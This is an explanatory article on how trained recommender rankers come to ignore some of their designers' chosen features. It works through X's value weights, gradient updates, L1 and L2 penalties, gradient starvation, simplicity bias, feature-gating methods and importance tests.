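# Why trained recommenders ignore some of their designers' features and learn structure nobody specified

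## How a recommender turns chosen features into learned weights

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a large stock of videos, posts, products or songs. Such systems produce the home page of a video site, the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) and the "you may also like" row in an online shop. Most large ones use machine learning. Engineers supply records of how people responded to the items they were shown, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until it predicts those responses well. The system then ranks new items by the model's predictions.

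Engineers choose a recommender's inputs, called features, such as a video's age, its topic, the share of earlier viewers who clicked on it, and the viewer's language. Training then determines how much each feature counts, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A feature that the team thought important can end up with no influence on the ranking, and the numbers inside the model can come to carry information that no single feature supplied.

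### From candidates to a final score

*E2E-GRec* (2025) lists three stages in a typical pipeline: candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Candidate generation uses a fast search to cut billions of items down to a small subset. Ranking scores each item in that subset with a larger, slower model. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for factors the scores leave out, such as variety, fairness or revenue.

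X is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. According to the README released with the May version (X, 2026), a request begins with the user's recent likes, replies and other engagements and the list of accounts the user follows. The software then gathers candidate posts, taking recent ones from followed accounts and using a similarity search to find others from everyone else. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked or muted account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that the software gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 after scoring and shows 35.

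The scoring starts from features. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the inputs of ranking models into user profiles, item attributes and contextual signals such as the time of day or the type of device. *EASformer* (2026) describes an industrial ranker that also uses statistics combining a user with an item, such as how often this user has clicked on videos from this channel. The distinction that will matter more later is between historical features, which record past engagement with an item, such as its click count or click rate, and content features, which describe the item's own text, images and topic. A video uploaded a minute ago has content features but almost no history.

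Some features are already numbers. Others are categories, such as a post's language, which can't be multiplied by a weight. Recommenders usually represent a category, user or item with an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. *ShuffleGate* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on trimming features by a team from the video platform Bilibili and two universities, describes the standard arrangement. Each field has its own table, with one row for each value the field can take. For a post in Portuguese, the software looks up the Portuguese row in the language table, does the same for every other field, and joins the rows end to end into one list. The numbers in each row usually start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them, and no engineer specifies what each one should mean.

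That long list passes through a neural network, which is a stack of layers that multiply, add and nonlinearly transform the numbers they receive. The network ends in several output heads, one for each action the system predicts. One head gives the probability that this user will like this post, and another gives the probability of a reply. X's May README lists fifteen such actions, including unwelcome ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. According to the unofficial reading, the August code has about sixty.

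A feed needs one score per post, though, and the model has produced dozens of numbers. X multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number and adds up the results:

final score = Σ (value weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The fixed numbers are value weights, which people set by hand. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the August 2026 values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. The like and the reply each add 0.05 and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the sum is 0.0766. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.05%, the report term becomes −0.117 and the sum falls below zero.

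*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Some readers of the code divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.

The order of posts can still change after the sum, because the August code then reduces some scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep progressively less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%.

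### What people set and what training sets

"Weight" has two meanings here. A value weight is a number people set to combine predictions into a score. A learned weight is a parameter, set during training, that governs how an input affects a prediction. The claim that X gives replies ten times the weight of likes is about value weights. It doesn't cover which features raise or lower the predicted chance of a reply.

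Besides the value weights, people choose the features, the labels and the architecture. The labels are the actions that count as the right answer in training, such as a click or thirty seconds of watching. The architecture covers the number of layers, the length of the embeddings and what connects to what. Where one model predicts several actions, people usually also set how much an error on each action counts during training. The model learns everything else in training, and there is a lot of it. Criteo, a public data set of advertising clicks, has 39 features, but Huang and colleagues worked with a model of it that had 270 million embedding entries. X's value weights fit in a configuration file, while even the miniature ranking model that the company released in May comes as an archive of about 3 gigabytes.

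Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, report that employees typically choose value weights based on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions of a system to different users. They cite leaked TikTok documents with a formula of the same form as X's, built from likes, comments, plays and playing time. They also report that when Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a thumbs-up, internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

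The best value weights depend partly on the trained model's predictions. In the simplest case that Milli and colleagues analyse, where no content creator tries to game the ranking, the ideal weight on a behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the model's predictions of it. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to perform the action on the item they would value more on reflection. Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, while clicks have 0.1 and 0.005. The ratios are 10 for likes and 20 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight. Clicks reveal less about what the user values, but the model's predictions of them vary much less.

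Changing a value weight takes one edit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, on Twitter's 2023 code release, noted that platforms adjust such weights frequently. X's August 2026 release included the parameters that weigh the different signals, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. That same month, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait in people's feeds. He said staff had therefore given it "a 15x boost" on friends' posts. The unofficial reading of the code describes a smaller boost. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the base reply weight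 of 5, which multiplies it by four.

The August figures are also out of date if an unverified thread is right. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick lists four later changes to the weight on "not interested", from −43.2 to −55.72, and puts the weight on a like at 0.708. These edits affect learned weights only indirectly. They change the ranking and therefore which posts people see, and people's reactions to those posts become the next batch of training data.

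In August, X's model predicted whether a user would dwell on a post, but the value weight on that prediction was exactly zero, while each predicted second of dwelling added 0.004 to the score. Someone set that zero by hand in a file, whereas a learned weight can reach zero without anyone intending it.

X says in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that its ranker learns relevance from each user's engagement history. This greatly shortens the list of inputs, but someone still decided to use an engagement history, which actions it would include, and what the model would receive about each post. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a deployment with similarly few inputs, in which the ranking part takes only the user's history and an item's identifier and short sequence of codes. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), by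 contrast, describes a system that combines a model of the user's history with a rich set of production features. It makes sense to ask which of LinkedIn's many chosen features affect the ranking, while for a system with only a few inputs the main question is what the embeddings have come to represent.

### One training step, worked by hand

Logistic regression is about the smallest model that shows how training sets a weight. Take a video site that needs the probability p that a user clicks on a video. Each feature j has a value x_j and a learned weight w_j. The model multiplies the two, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

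p = sigmoid(b + Σ w_j x_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero gives p = 0.5, a large positive total gives p near 1, and a large negative total gives p near 0.

Training needs a measure of error. A common choice is binary cross-entropy, which *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses for its base model. The error is −log p if the user clicked and −log(1 − p) if the user did not, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one. Write y = 1 for a click and y = 0 for no click. The slope of the error with respect to w_j then works out as (p − y) × x_j. Training moves each weight a small step down that slope:

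change in w_j = rate × (y − p) × x_j

The rate is a small number that engineers choose. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and x_j determines how much of the correction goes to feature j's weight.

Suppose the site uses three features: past click rate, topic match and number of reports. Engineers usually rescale features before training, so a past click rate of 2 can mean two standard deviations above the average video. The weights and b start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first video has a past click rate of 2, a topic match of 1 and no reports. The model gives p = 0.5. The user clicks, so y − p = 0.5.

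| Feature | Value x_j | Change in learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Past click rate | 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 |
| Topic match | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Reports | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

The constant b behaves like the weight of a feature that always equals 1, so it rises by 0.05. For the same video, the model now computes 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.3, and p rises to about 0.57.

Past click rate got twice the weight of topic match because the two features had values of 2 and 1 in a single example, not because an engineer chose that ratio. The weight on reports stayed at zero because the video had no reports, so it doesn't show whether reports are informative. If the user skipped a video with three reports, to which the model had given p = 0.5, that weight would change by 0.1 × (−0.5) × 3 = −0.15.

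Large networks learn by the same principle. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter, in every layer, would have changed the error, then adjusts the parameter to reduce that error. It adjusts embedding rows this way too. In the basic setup, a row changes only when its category appears in the data, so a Portuguese video changes the row for Portuguese but not the one for Finnish.

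### Four meanings of "zero weight"

In the logistic ranker a feature has one weight, and it is clear what it means for that weight to be zero. In a network one feature can feed thousands of parameters. People who say that such a model "gives no weight" to a feature may mean any of these:

1. **Zero parameters.** Every learned weight that carries the feature into the model is zero.
2. **No effect on the output.** Changing the feature's value, with everything else fixed, never changes a prediction.
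3. **Zero reliance.** Reliance is the fall in a trained model's accuracy when someone shuffles a feature's values among the examples, or blanks them. Here shuffling costs nothing.
4. **Dispensability.** A model retrained without the feature performs as well.

In the ideal case each of these implies the next. If every weight on a feature is zero, its value cannot reach the output, so shuffling it changes no predictions and accuracy stays the same. Zero reliance in turn implies dispensability. Shuffling gives each example a value from another example, so the accuracy after shuffling is, in effect, an average over possible substitute values. At least one of those values must do as well as the average, which equals the original accuracy when reliance is zero. Fixing the feature at that value for every video gives a model that ignores the feature and performs as well as the original. Retraining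 without the feature will match that model if it finds the best model available, but real training uses finite data and stops early, so it can fall short.

None of the implications runs backwards.

Suppose the logistic ranker receives the past click rate twice, under two different names. Because the copies are identical, they receive the same updates and end up with equal weights. Shuffling the values of one copy turns half of the signal into noise, so accuracy falls. The trained model therefore relies on both copies, but either one is dispensable, because retraining without it shifts its weight to the other.

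If the designers next give every video a random number as a feature, the clicked videos in a limited training set will by chance have slightly higher or lower numbers than the rest, and the weight will settle slightly off zero, perhaps at 0.02. Changing the number then changes the prediction, which can decide which of two nearly tied videos comes first. On new data, however, the number has no connection with clicks or any other feature, so shuffling it leaves accuracy the same on average. Reliance on the feature is therefore zero, even though the output responds to it.

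In a simple example of the last case, a small network has two internal units that both take the video's age with a weight of 1. The output layer adds the first unit and subtracts the second, so the two paths cancel whatever the age. The feature has no effect on the output, even though none of its parameters is zero.

Small parameters can also mislead. If engineers record a video's age in seconds, a learned weight of −0.000002 looks negligible, but it amounts to about −0.17 per day. Huang and colleagues describe a related problem in methods that select features by giving each one a learned multiplier and pushing the multipliers towards zero. As a multiplier shrinks, training enlarges the feature's other weights to compensate. A multiplier of 0.01 on a weight of 50 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1 on a weight of 0.5.

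So anyone who reports a finding about a feature has to state whether it concerns zero reliance or dispensability. Zero reliance means that the deployed model's predictions don't depend on the feature, at least on the data used for the test. A feature is dispensable if a different model could do as well with only the remaining inputs. A team may still keep a dispensable feature as a backup in case another data feed breaks.

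### The designers' model

The engineers who build a ranker hold views about which inputs matter and why. Those views guide what they log, what they pay to compute and what they tell managers, users and regulators. The rest of the discussion will call this account the designers' model. It can be stated as a set of claims that evidence could contradict. For the video site with its three features they might run as follows:

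1. **Inputs.** The predictions depend on past click rate, topic match and reports, and on nothing else about the user or the video. Evidence that the model tracks something the engineers never supplied, through some combination of what they did supply, would count against this.
2. **Use.** Each of the three features makes a difference. Zero reliance on any of them would be a counterexample.
3. **Order.** Topic match matters more than past click rate. The claim fails if shuffling past click rate costs more accuracy.
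4. **Direction.** More reports lower the predicted chance of a click. One can check this by raising the number of reports and watching the output.
5. **Roles.** Each part of the network does the job its name suggests, so that a table of topic embeddings, for example, represents topics. A part that sits idle, or that does some other job, contradicts this.
6. **Scope.** All of this holds for new videos and for small groups of users as well as on average, and it will still hold after the next retraining.

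Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A ranker may use all three features in the expected directions and still get the order wrong, or it may get everything right for established videos and nothing right for new ones. Some failures are harmless, such as when the ranker ignores a feature that duplicates another. Others mean that a company's explanation of its own ranking is false.

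The engineers' expectations affect training only through the features, labels, architecture and settings they supply. The update rule then adjusts each weight according to the prediction error and the value of the input, whether or not the result matches what the engineers expected.

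## How training drives a feature's weight to zero

Over many training examples, a weight stops moving when the prediction error times the feature's value averages out to zero:

average of (y − p) × x_j = 0

A weight of zero can satisfy this condition if the other features already contain everything the feature could contribute. A weight can also end at or near zero because a penalty outweighs its benefit, or because a feature that is easier to learn removes most of the error first. Engineers sometimes add a component to the model solely to switch features off.

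### Features that add nothing to the others

A model is well specified if some setting of its weights gives the true probabilities. In such a model, the best weight on a feature is zero whenever the outcome is independent of that feature given the others, even if the feature predicts the outcome well on its own.

Suppose the video site adds a feature that records whether the thumbnail shows a face. Videos with a high past click rate have a 20% chance of a click and the rest have a 5% chance, with or without a face. But 80% of videos with faces have a high past click rate, compared with 30% of those without. On its own, the face feature would therefore help predict clicks, since showings with a face get clicks 17% of the time (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%) and showings without one 9.5% of the time. Once the model has the right weight on past click rate, though, its errors average zero among videos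 with faces and among videos without them, so nothing moves the weight on faces away from zero.

This argument assumes that the site knows each video's true click rate. For a new video it has only a rough measurement, so a feature that deserves no weight for established videos can deserve a lot. If 2 of the first 20 viewers clicked, the video could belong to either group, and knowing whether the thumbnail has a face helps to tell which. With the numbers above, the chance of a click is about 16% if the thumbnail has a face and 9% if it doesn't.

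When a model is misspecified, an informative feature can get zero weight while a redundant one gets a large weight. Say the feature "length" is −1 for short videos, 0 for medium and 1 for long ones, all equally common, and viewers click on 20% of medium videos and 5% of the others. Length completely determines the click probability. But a logistic model's prediction can only rise or fall steadily with length, and short and long videos are clicked equally often, so the best weight on length is zero. If engineers add a flag for "medium length", the flag gets a weight of about 1.56, the difference in log-odds between 20% and 5%, even though it contains no information that length didn't already contain. The weight on length stays at zero.

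Some real data comes close to the well-specified case. Huang and colleagues, the Bilibili team, built a model for MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings, and measured it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.8105 when the model used the film's title, its genres and the user's ID. Adding the user's age, gender, occupation or postcode, one at a time, changed it by at most 0.0002. Those attributes could well predict taste, but each user has only one value for each of them in the data, so a model with a separate embedding for every user can absorb their effect. It couldn't do that for a new user, whose embedding is still untrained.

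### Copies and near-copies

When two features carry the same information, the outcome depends on how training splits the work. Let the second feature be a scaled copy of the first, x₂ = a·x₁, and start both weights at zero. Every update to w₂ is then a times the update to w₁, because the prediction error is the same and only the feature's value differs. So w₂ = a·w₁ throughout training, and the joint effect on the model's total is

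w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁x₁ + (a·w₁)(a·x₁) = (1 + a²)·w₁x₁

The second feature's share of this effect is a² / (1 + a²). This is half when a = 1 but only about 1% (0.01 / 1.01) when a = 0.1, even though the two features are equally informative. The factor a is squared because the smaller copy gets a smaller weight, which then multiplies a smaller value.

The formula depends on using plain gradient descent and starting the weights at zero. If the weights start at random values, w₂ − a·w₁ keeps its starting value throughout training. Adam, the optimiser that Huang and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. That cancels the factor a in the updates, so both weights grow at about the same speed and the second feature's share becomes a / (1 + a), or 9% at a = 0.1. On the same data, the feature therefore appears nine times as important as it does under plain gradient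 descent.

An L1 penalty, which adds a term to the loss proportional to the absolute size of each weight, drives the smaller copy's weight to exactly zero. At a = 0.1, x₂ needs a weight ten times as large as x₁ to produce the same effect, so the penalty is smallest when the whole effect comes through x₁. If a is exactly 1, all splits have the same penalty, so L1 doesn't determine the split. An L2 penalty uses the square of each weight instead. It divides the effect in the same proportion as gradient descent from zero, so the smaller copy keeps its 1%.

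Film titles and film IDs in MovieLens are also near-copies, though they are categories with embeddings rather than numbers. When Huang and colleagues added the film ID to their model, which already used title, genres and user ID, the AUC fell from 0.8105 to 0.8099. The model doesn't need the ID when it has the title, but it probably wouldn't need the title if it had the ID, so the result doesn't show that film IDs carry no information about ratings.

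### Penalties on the size of weights

Engineers add penalties to prevent a model from fitting accidents in the training data, and L1 penalties also save memory. Near its minimum, the error as a function of one weight looks like a parabola. Call the best unpenalised weight u and the curvature of the parabola h. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

½·h·(w − u)² + λ·|w|

For positive w the slope is h(w − u) + λ, which is zero at w = u − λ/h. That solution counts only if it really is positive. For negative w the same reasoning gives u + λ/h, which has to be negative. If u lies between −λ/h and λ/h, neither solution is valid, and moving away from zero in either direction costs more in penalty than it saves in error. The result is the soft threshold:

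w = sign(u) × max(|u| − λ/h, 0)

Replacing λ|w| with ½λw² gives the L2 solution, w = u × h/(h + λ), which is smaller than u but never zero unless u is. With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the two penalties treat a useless feature and a useful one as follows:

| Weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

L1 removes the weight of 0.02, such as the random-number feature picked up by chance. It also takes 0.1 off the useful weight.

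The threshold works badly for rare features. At w = 0, the slope of the error is the average of (p − y)·x_j over all examples, and the weight stays at zero if that average is smaller in magnitude than λ. If a feature equals 1 in one example out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest, the magnitude can't exceed 0.0001, so any λ above that keeps the weight at zero, even if the feature predicts the outcome perfectly every time it occurs. A user's report of a video could easily be that rare.

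Gradient descent doesn't usually land on the exact zero that the formula promises, since each step overshoots to one side or the other. Google met this problem in its models for predicting clicks on ads. McMahan and colleagues described the company's solution in *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal, short for "follow the regularised leader". For each feature the software keeps a running total z, which is simply the sum of past gradients for as long as the weight is zero, and computes the weight from it:

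w = 0 if |z| ≤ λ₁; otherwise w = −(z − sign(z)·λ₁) / ((β + √n)/α + λ₂)

Here n is the sum of the squared gradients, α and β set the learning rate, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties. The first case applies a soft threshold to accumulated evidence. With λ₁ = 1, a feature whose gradients all have the same sign and a size of 0.5 keeps a weight of zero for two examples and gets a nonzero weight at the third. A rare but consistent feature can therefore enter the model eventually, and the serving software doesn't need to store weights that are still zero.

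Deep rankers more often use L2 penalties, or weight decay. The penalty's slope is λw, so each step multiplies the weight by (1 − learning rate × λ) and then adds the update from the data. If the data give no update for a feature, its weight shrinks by the same factor at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, that factor is 0.9999, which leaves 37% of the starting weight after 10,000 steps and 0.005% after 100,000.

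Without weight decay, an unused weight doesn't shrink. Networks start with small random weights, and if a feature is always 0 in training, perhaps because its data feed is broken, its weights receive no gradient and keep their initial values. If the feed is fixed after training and delivers a value of 3, a leftover weight of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the unit's input. These leftover weights look like ordinary parameters but encode nothing the network learned.

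### Easy features learn first

The routes so far concern where training ends up if it runs long enough. Another depends on how quickly each feature's weight is learned. For an example that the user clicked on, p starts at 0.5, so every feature's weight is updated using an error of 0.5. If one feature is so easy to use that it soon brings p to 0.99, the error falls to 0.01, and the example changes a slower feature's weight only one-fiftieth as much as it would have at the start. Unless training lasts very long, the slower feature's weight stays close to where it began.

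*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its model case, one feature occurs in every example of a class and another occurs in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They measure a feature's strength by its size and how closely it lines up with the labels, and they call the trained network's use of a feature its response to that feature. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, in a two-class problem with a very wide network that can be approximated as linear in its parameters.

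In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to sort points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could barely separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not change this.

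Another experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the network has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, well below guessing, while a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because 25% of the labels in the data set are flipped at random. Shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, so colour was the better predictor in training, and any sensible method would have relied on it.

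Their test on photographs of celebrities, which involved telling blond hair from dark, is closer to a practical problem. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the group the network classified least accurately. The researchers then tried spectral decoupling, which penalises the square of the network's output to prevent a single strong feature from making it very confident. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. On the coloured digits, the same penalty raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still used colour but had also learned shape, which suggests that the information about shape had been available all along. Both results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since the digit experiment used the test conditions to tune its settings and the hair experiment needed four tuned settings.

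*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues prove the final response to the weaker feature falls, but don't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. Starvation is therefore a plausible mechanism for what they observed, but their theorem establishes only its outcome.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs only one piece if positive examples have high values and negative ones have low values, but four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis.

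The researchers built data sets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then measured how much the trained networks relied on these features by randomising them. With 249 banded features and one simple one, randomising all 249 left a perfect AUC unchanged, while randomising the simple one reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. The networks were able to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples.

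In those data the banded features added nothing to the simple one, so giving them zero weight was also statistically correct. In a more telling experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each banded feature was right 100% of the time, so using a banded feature would have removed every remaining error. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature and got about 95% on the test. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help.

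Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, one simple feature and one three-band feature. The weights on the simple feature grow, while those on the banded feature barely move from their small random starting values, so training leaves them near zero rather than pushing them there. The proof uses hinge loss, under which an example stops contributing to the gradient once the network classifies it with enough margin. This makes the starvation complete rather than fiftyfold.

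Simplicity is one of several things that make a feature easy. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They object that the notion of strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' work mixes the two. In their own data, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature was right less often, but they could amplify the shortcut by making its numbers larger. Since even an ideal classifier should make some use of the shortcut when the two features are correlated, they subtracted the ideal amount:

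shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the optimal classifier's reliance on it

When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times, networks relied on it more than they should have, and deeper networks did so even more. Linear models had almost no bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units created it. This fits the arithmetic for copies. In a linear model trained to its optimum, a small-scale feature with information of its own can get a larger weight, so scale decides the split only when two features are interchangeable. Hermann and colleagues also made images in which the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each partly predicted the label. An image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable predictor.

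In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a label that depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label alone. Similarly, if someone watches long videos at weekends and short ones on weekdays, neither video length nor day of the week might predict their clicks alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. They prove that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the pair. Even with enough data to learn the pair without the shortcut present, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

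That proof requires the exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the pair, in a separate group of units, without forgetting the shortcut. This makes sense because the shortcut fails on every exception, so the error on those examples stays large.

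In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the amount of data to affect which features a model uses. They treat learning as compression, where the goal is to minimize the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. If a complex feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per example, using it reduces the total only after 100,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that as the data grew, networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor would. More data ruled out trivial shortcuts, but in other cases less data kept networks from learning complex, unreliable cues.

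Whether a network ignores a feature can also depend on what "ignore" means. One of Shah and colleagues' data sets joined an image of a digit, 0 or 1, to an image of a car or a truck. All four image networks trained on it used the digit and disregarded the vehicle, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this data set and reports that networks generally do respond to the vehicle half, if the important features are taken to be the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis. Both results could be true, because a network may compute something about the vehicle internally while its output depends only on the digit.

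None of these experiments used a recommender, and their results may not carry over to one. Starvation in its strict form needs predictions close to certainty, and clicks aren't that predictable. A ranker that correctly gives a video a 5% chance of a click is wrong by 0.95 every time somebody clicks. Those errors are mostly noise, but if they still vary with a neglected feature, its weight keeps growing. Extrapolating from these experiments on images and synthetic data suggests that two kinds of feature are at risk in a ranker: those that matter only in combination with others, and those that matter only on the few examples where a strong feature such as past click rate misleads.

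### Masks that remove whole fields

Large companies may build thousands of candidate features, and each one takes up storage and time, so engineers use training to choose among them. The usual method multiplies each field's embedding by a learned gate between 0 and 1, adds a penalty on the gates, and then deletes the fields with the smallest gates. These gates are unrelated to the ones that divide work between experts.

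The size of a gate is a poor guide to a field's importance, because later weights can offset a small gate. *FairFS* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem layer bias. It reports that in a gate-based model trained on Criteo, an advertising data set, the sizes of the gates didn't match the amplification in the next layer.

Huang and colleagues' ShuffleGate avoids the problem by mixing in noise where other methods shrink the signal. For each field, the model receives

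g × (the real embedding) + (1 − g) × (the embedding from another, randomly chosen example)

A gate g controls how much of a field is replaced by noise. The field is intact at g = 1 and pure noise at g = 0, and no later layer can recover the lost information by multiplying. Training minimises the prediction error plus α times the average gate, so each gate's penalty is its value times α divided by the number of gates. The gate falls towards zero if, at every value of g, opening it slightly further reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty.

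The paper also claims that the gate reaches 1 whenever c exceeds the penalty α′, but the proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which isn't a valid step. One counterexample is an error that grows as c(1 − g)². The best gate is then 1 − α′/(2c), so a field whose c is twice its penalty gets a gate of 0.75. The paper's cut-off of 0.5 still makes sense for this error, because the gate exceeds 0.5 exactly when c exceeds α′.

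On MovieLens-1M, the gates were 0.995 for the title, 0.941 for the user ID, 0.757 for genres and below a millionth for the other six fields. Five of those six were redundant or negligible, but the timestamp was harmful. Adding it to the three retained fields cut the AUC from 0.8105 to 0.7938. Ordinary training on all nine fields gave an AUC of 0.7950, so it evidently hadn't driven the timestamp's influence to zero, even though the model would have done better on new data without the timestamp.

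Bilibili used ShuffleGate to delete more than 60% of the features in one of its online rankers. The company reports that its main business metrics stayed within 0.1% of the old system's during a six-month A/B test. The deleted features were therefore dispensable as a group, though the old model may still have relied on many of them.

*Light-FMP* (Bui, Ning and Wang, 2026) uses a mask that can reach exactly zero. For each field, it draws a number between 0 and 1 from a learned distribution, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. Any draw below about 0.083 therefore switches the field off. A term in the objective pushes the average mask towards a quota that engineers set, by default half the fields, so training has to drop some fields whether or not they are useful. The mask learns from only 2,000 of Criteo's 45.8 million examples,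 which takes two minutes. A category that occurs once in 10,000 examples will most likely not appear among them.

Bui and colleagues report that removing half of Criteo's fields raised one ranker's AUC from 0.7913 to 0.8022. When Huang and colleagues removed half the fields from the same data set, AUC fell from 0.8014 to 0.7984. Bui and colleagues cite a standard by which a difference of 0.001 is substantial. Differences between the baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. With all the fields included, the Wide & Deep architecture scored 0.8014 for Huang and colleagues but 0.7746 for Bui and colleagues. Removing fields may have corrected some of the faults of a poorly trained model. In the better-trained model, the discarded fields still carried a little information.

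Bui and colleagues also varied the quota and found that the mask consistently discarded the same six fields, including C8, C9 and C17. Criteo published its fields without saying what they mean, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's engineers would have expected these six to be discarded.

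## Measuring which features a deployed ranker uses

Engineers can't tell from a deep network's parameters which features it uses, so they remove or scramble a feature and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They can shuffle the feature's values among the examples, replace them all with one blank value, or retrain the model without the feature. They can also estimate its Shapley value, which is the change in accuracy from adding the feature, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. These methods can give very different results for the same feature in the same model.

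### Four tests of a duplicated feature

Suppose the video site has a model that predicts how long a user will watch a video. It receives the video's past average watch time twice, under two names, and training has given each copy a weight of 0.5. Engineers have rescaled the past average to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true watch time equals the past average plus unpredictable noise. The model's predictions are therefore as good as they can be. Each test adds the following amount to its average squared error:

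| Test | One copy | Both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the values among videos | 0.5 | 2 |
| Replace the values with their average | 0.25 | 1 |
| Retrain without them | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, with averages as blanks | 0.5 | 1 |

Shuffling, also called permutation importance, needs no training. An engineer runs the frozen model once on the intact data and once more for each feature, with that feature's values shuffled across examples. But when features are correlated, shuffling creates examples that could never occur, such as a video uploaded a minute ago that already has a million views. Training didn't constrain the model's output for such a video, so part of the measured loss may come from arbitrary behaviour. Shuffling both copies together also overstates the loss. It is 2, compared with 1 for a model with no information, because the shuffled values still push the predictions up and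 down at random.

One remedy is to swap values only between videos that are alike in their other features. A duplicated feature then gets a reliance of zero, because the swapped videos already share its value. This method measures the information a feature adds to the rest, but engineers first have to estimate how all the features depend on one another.

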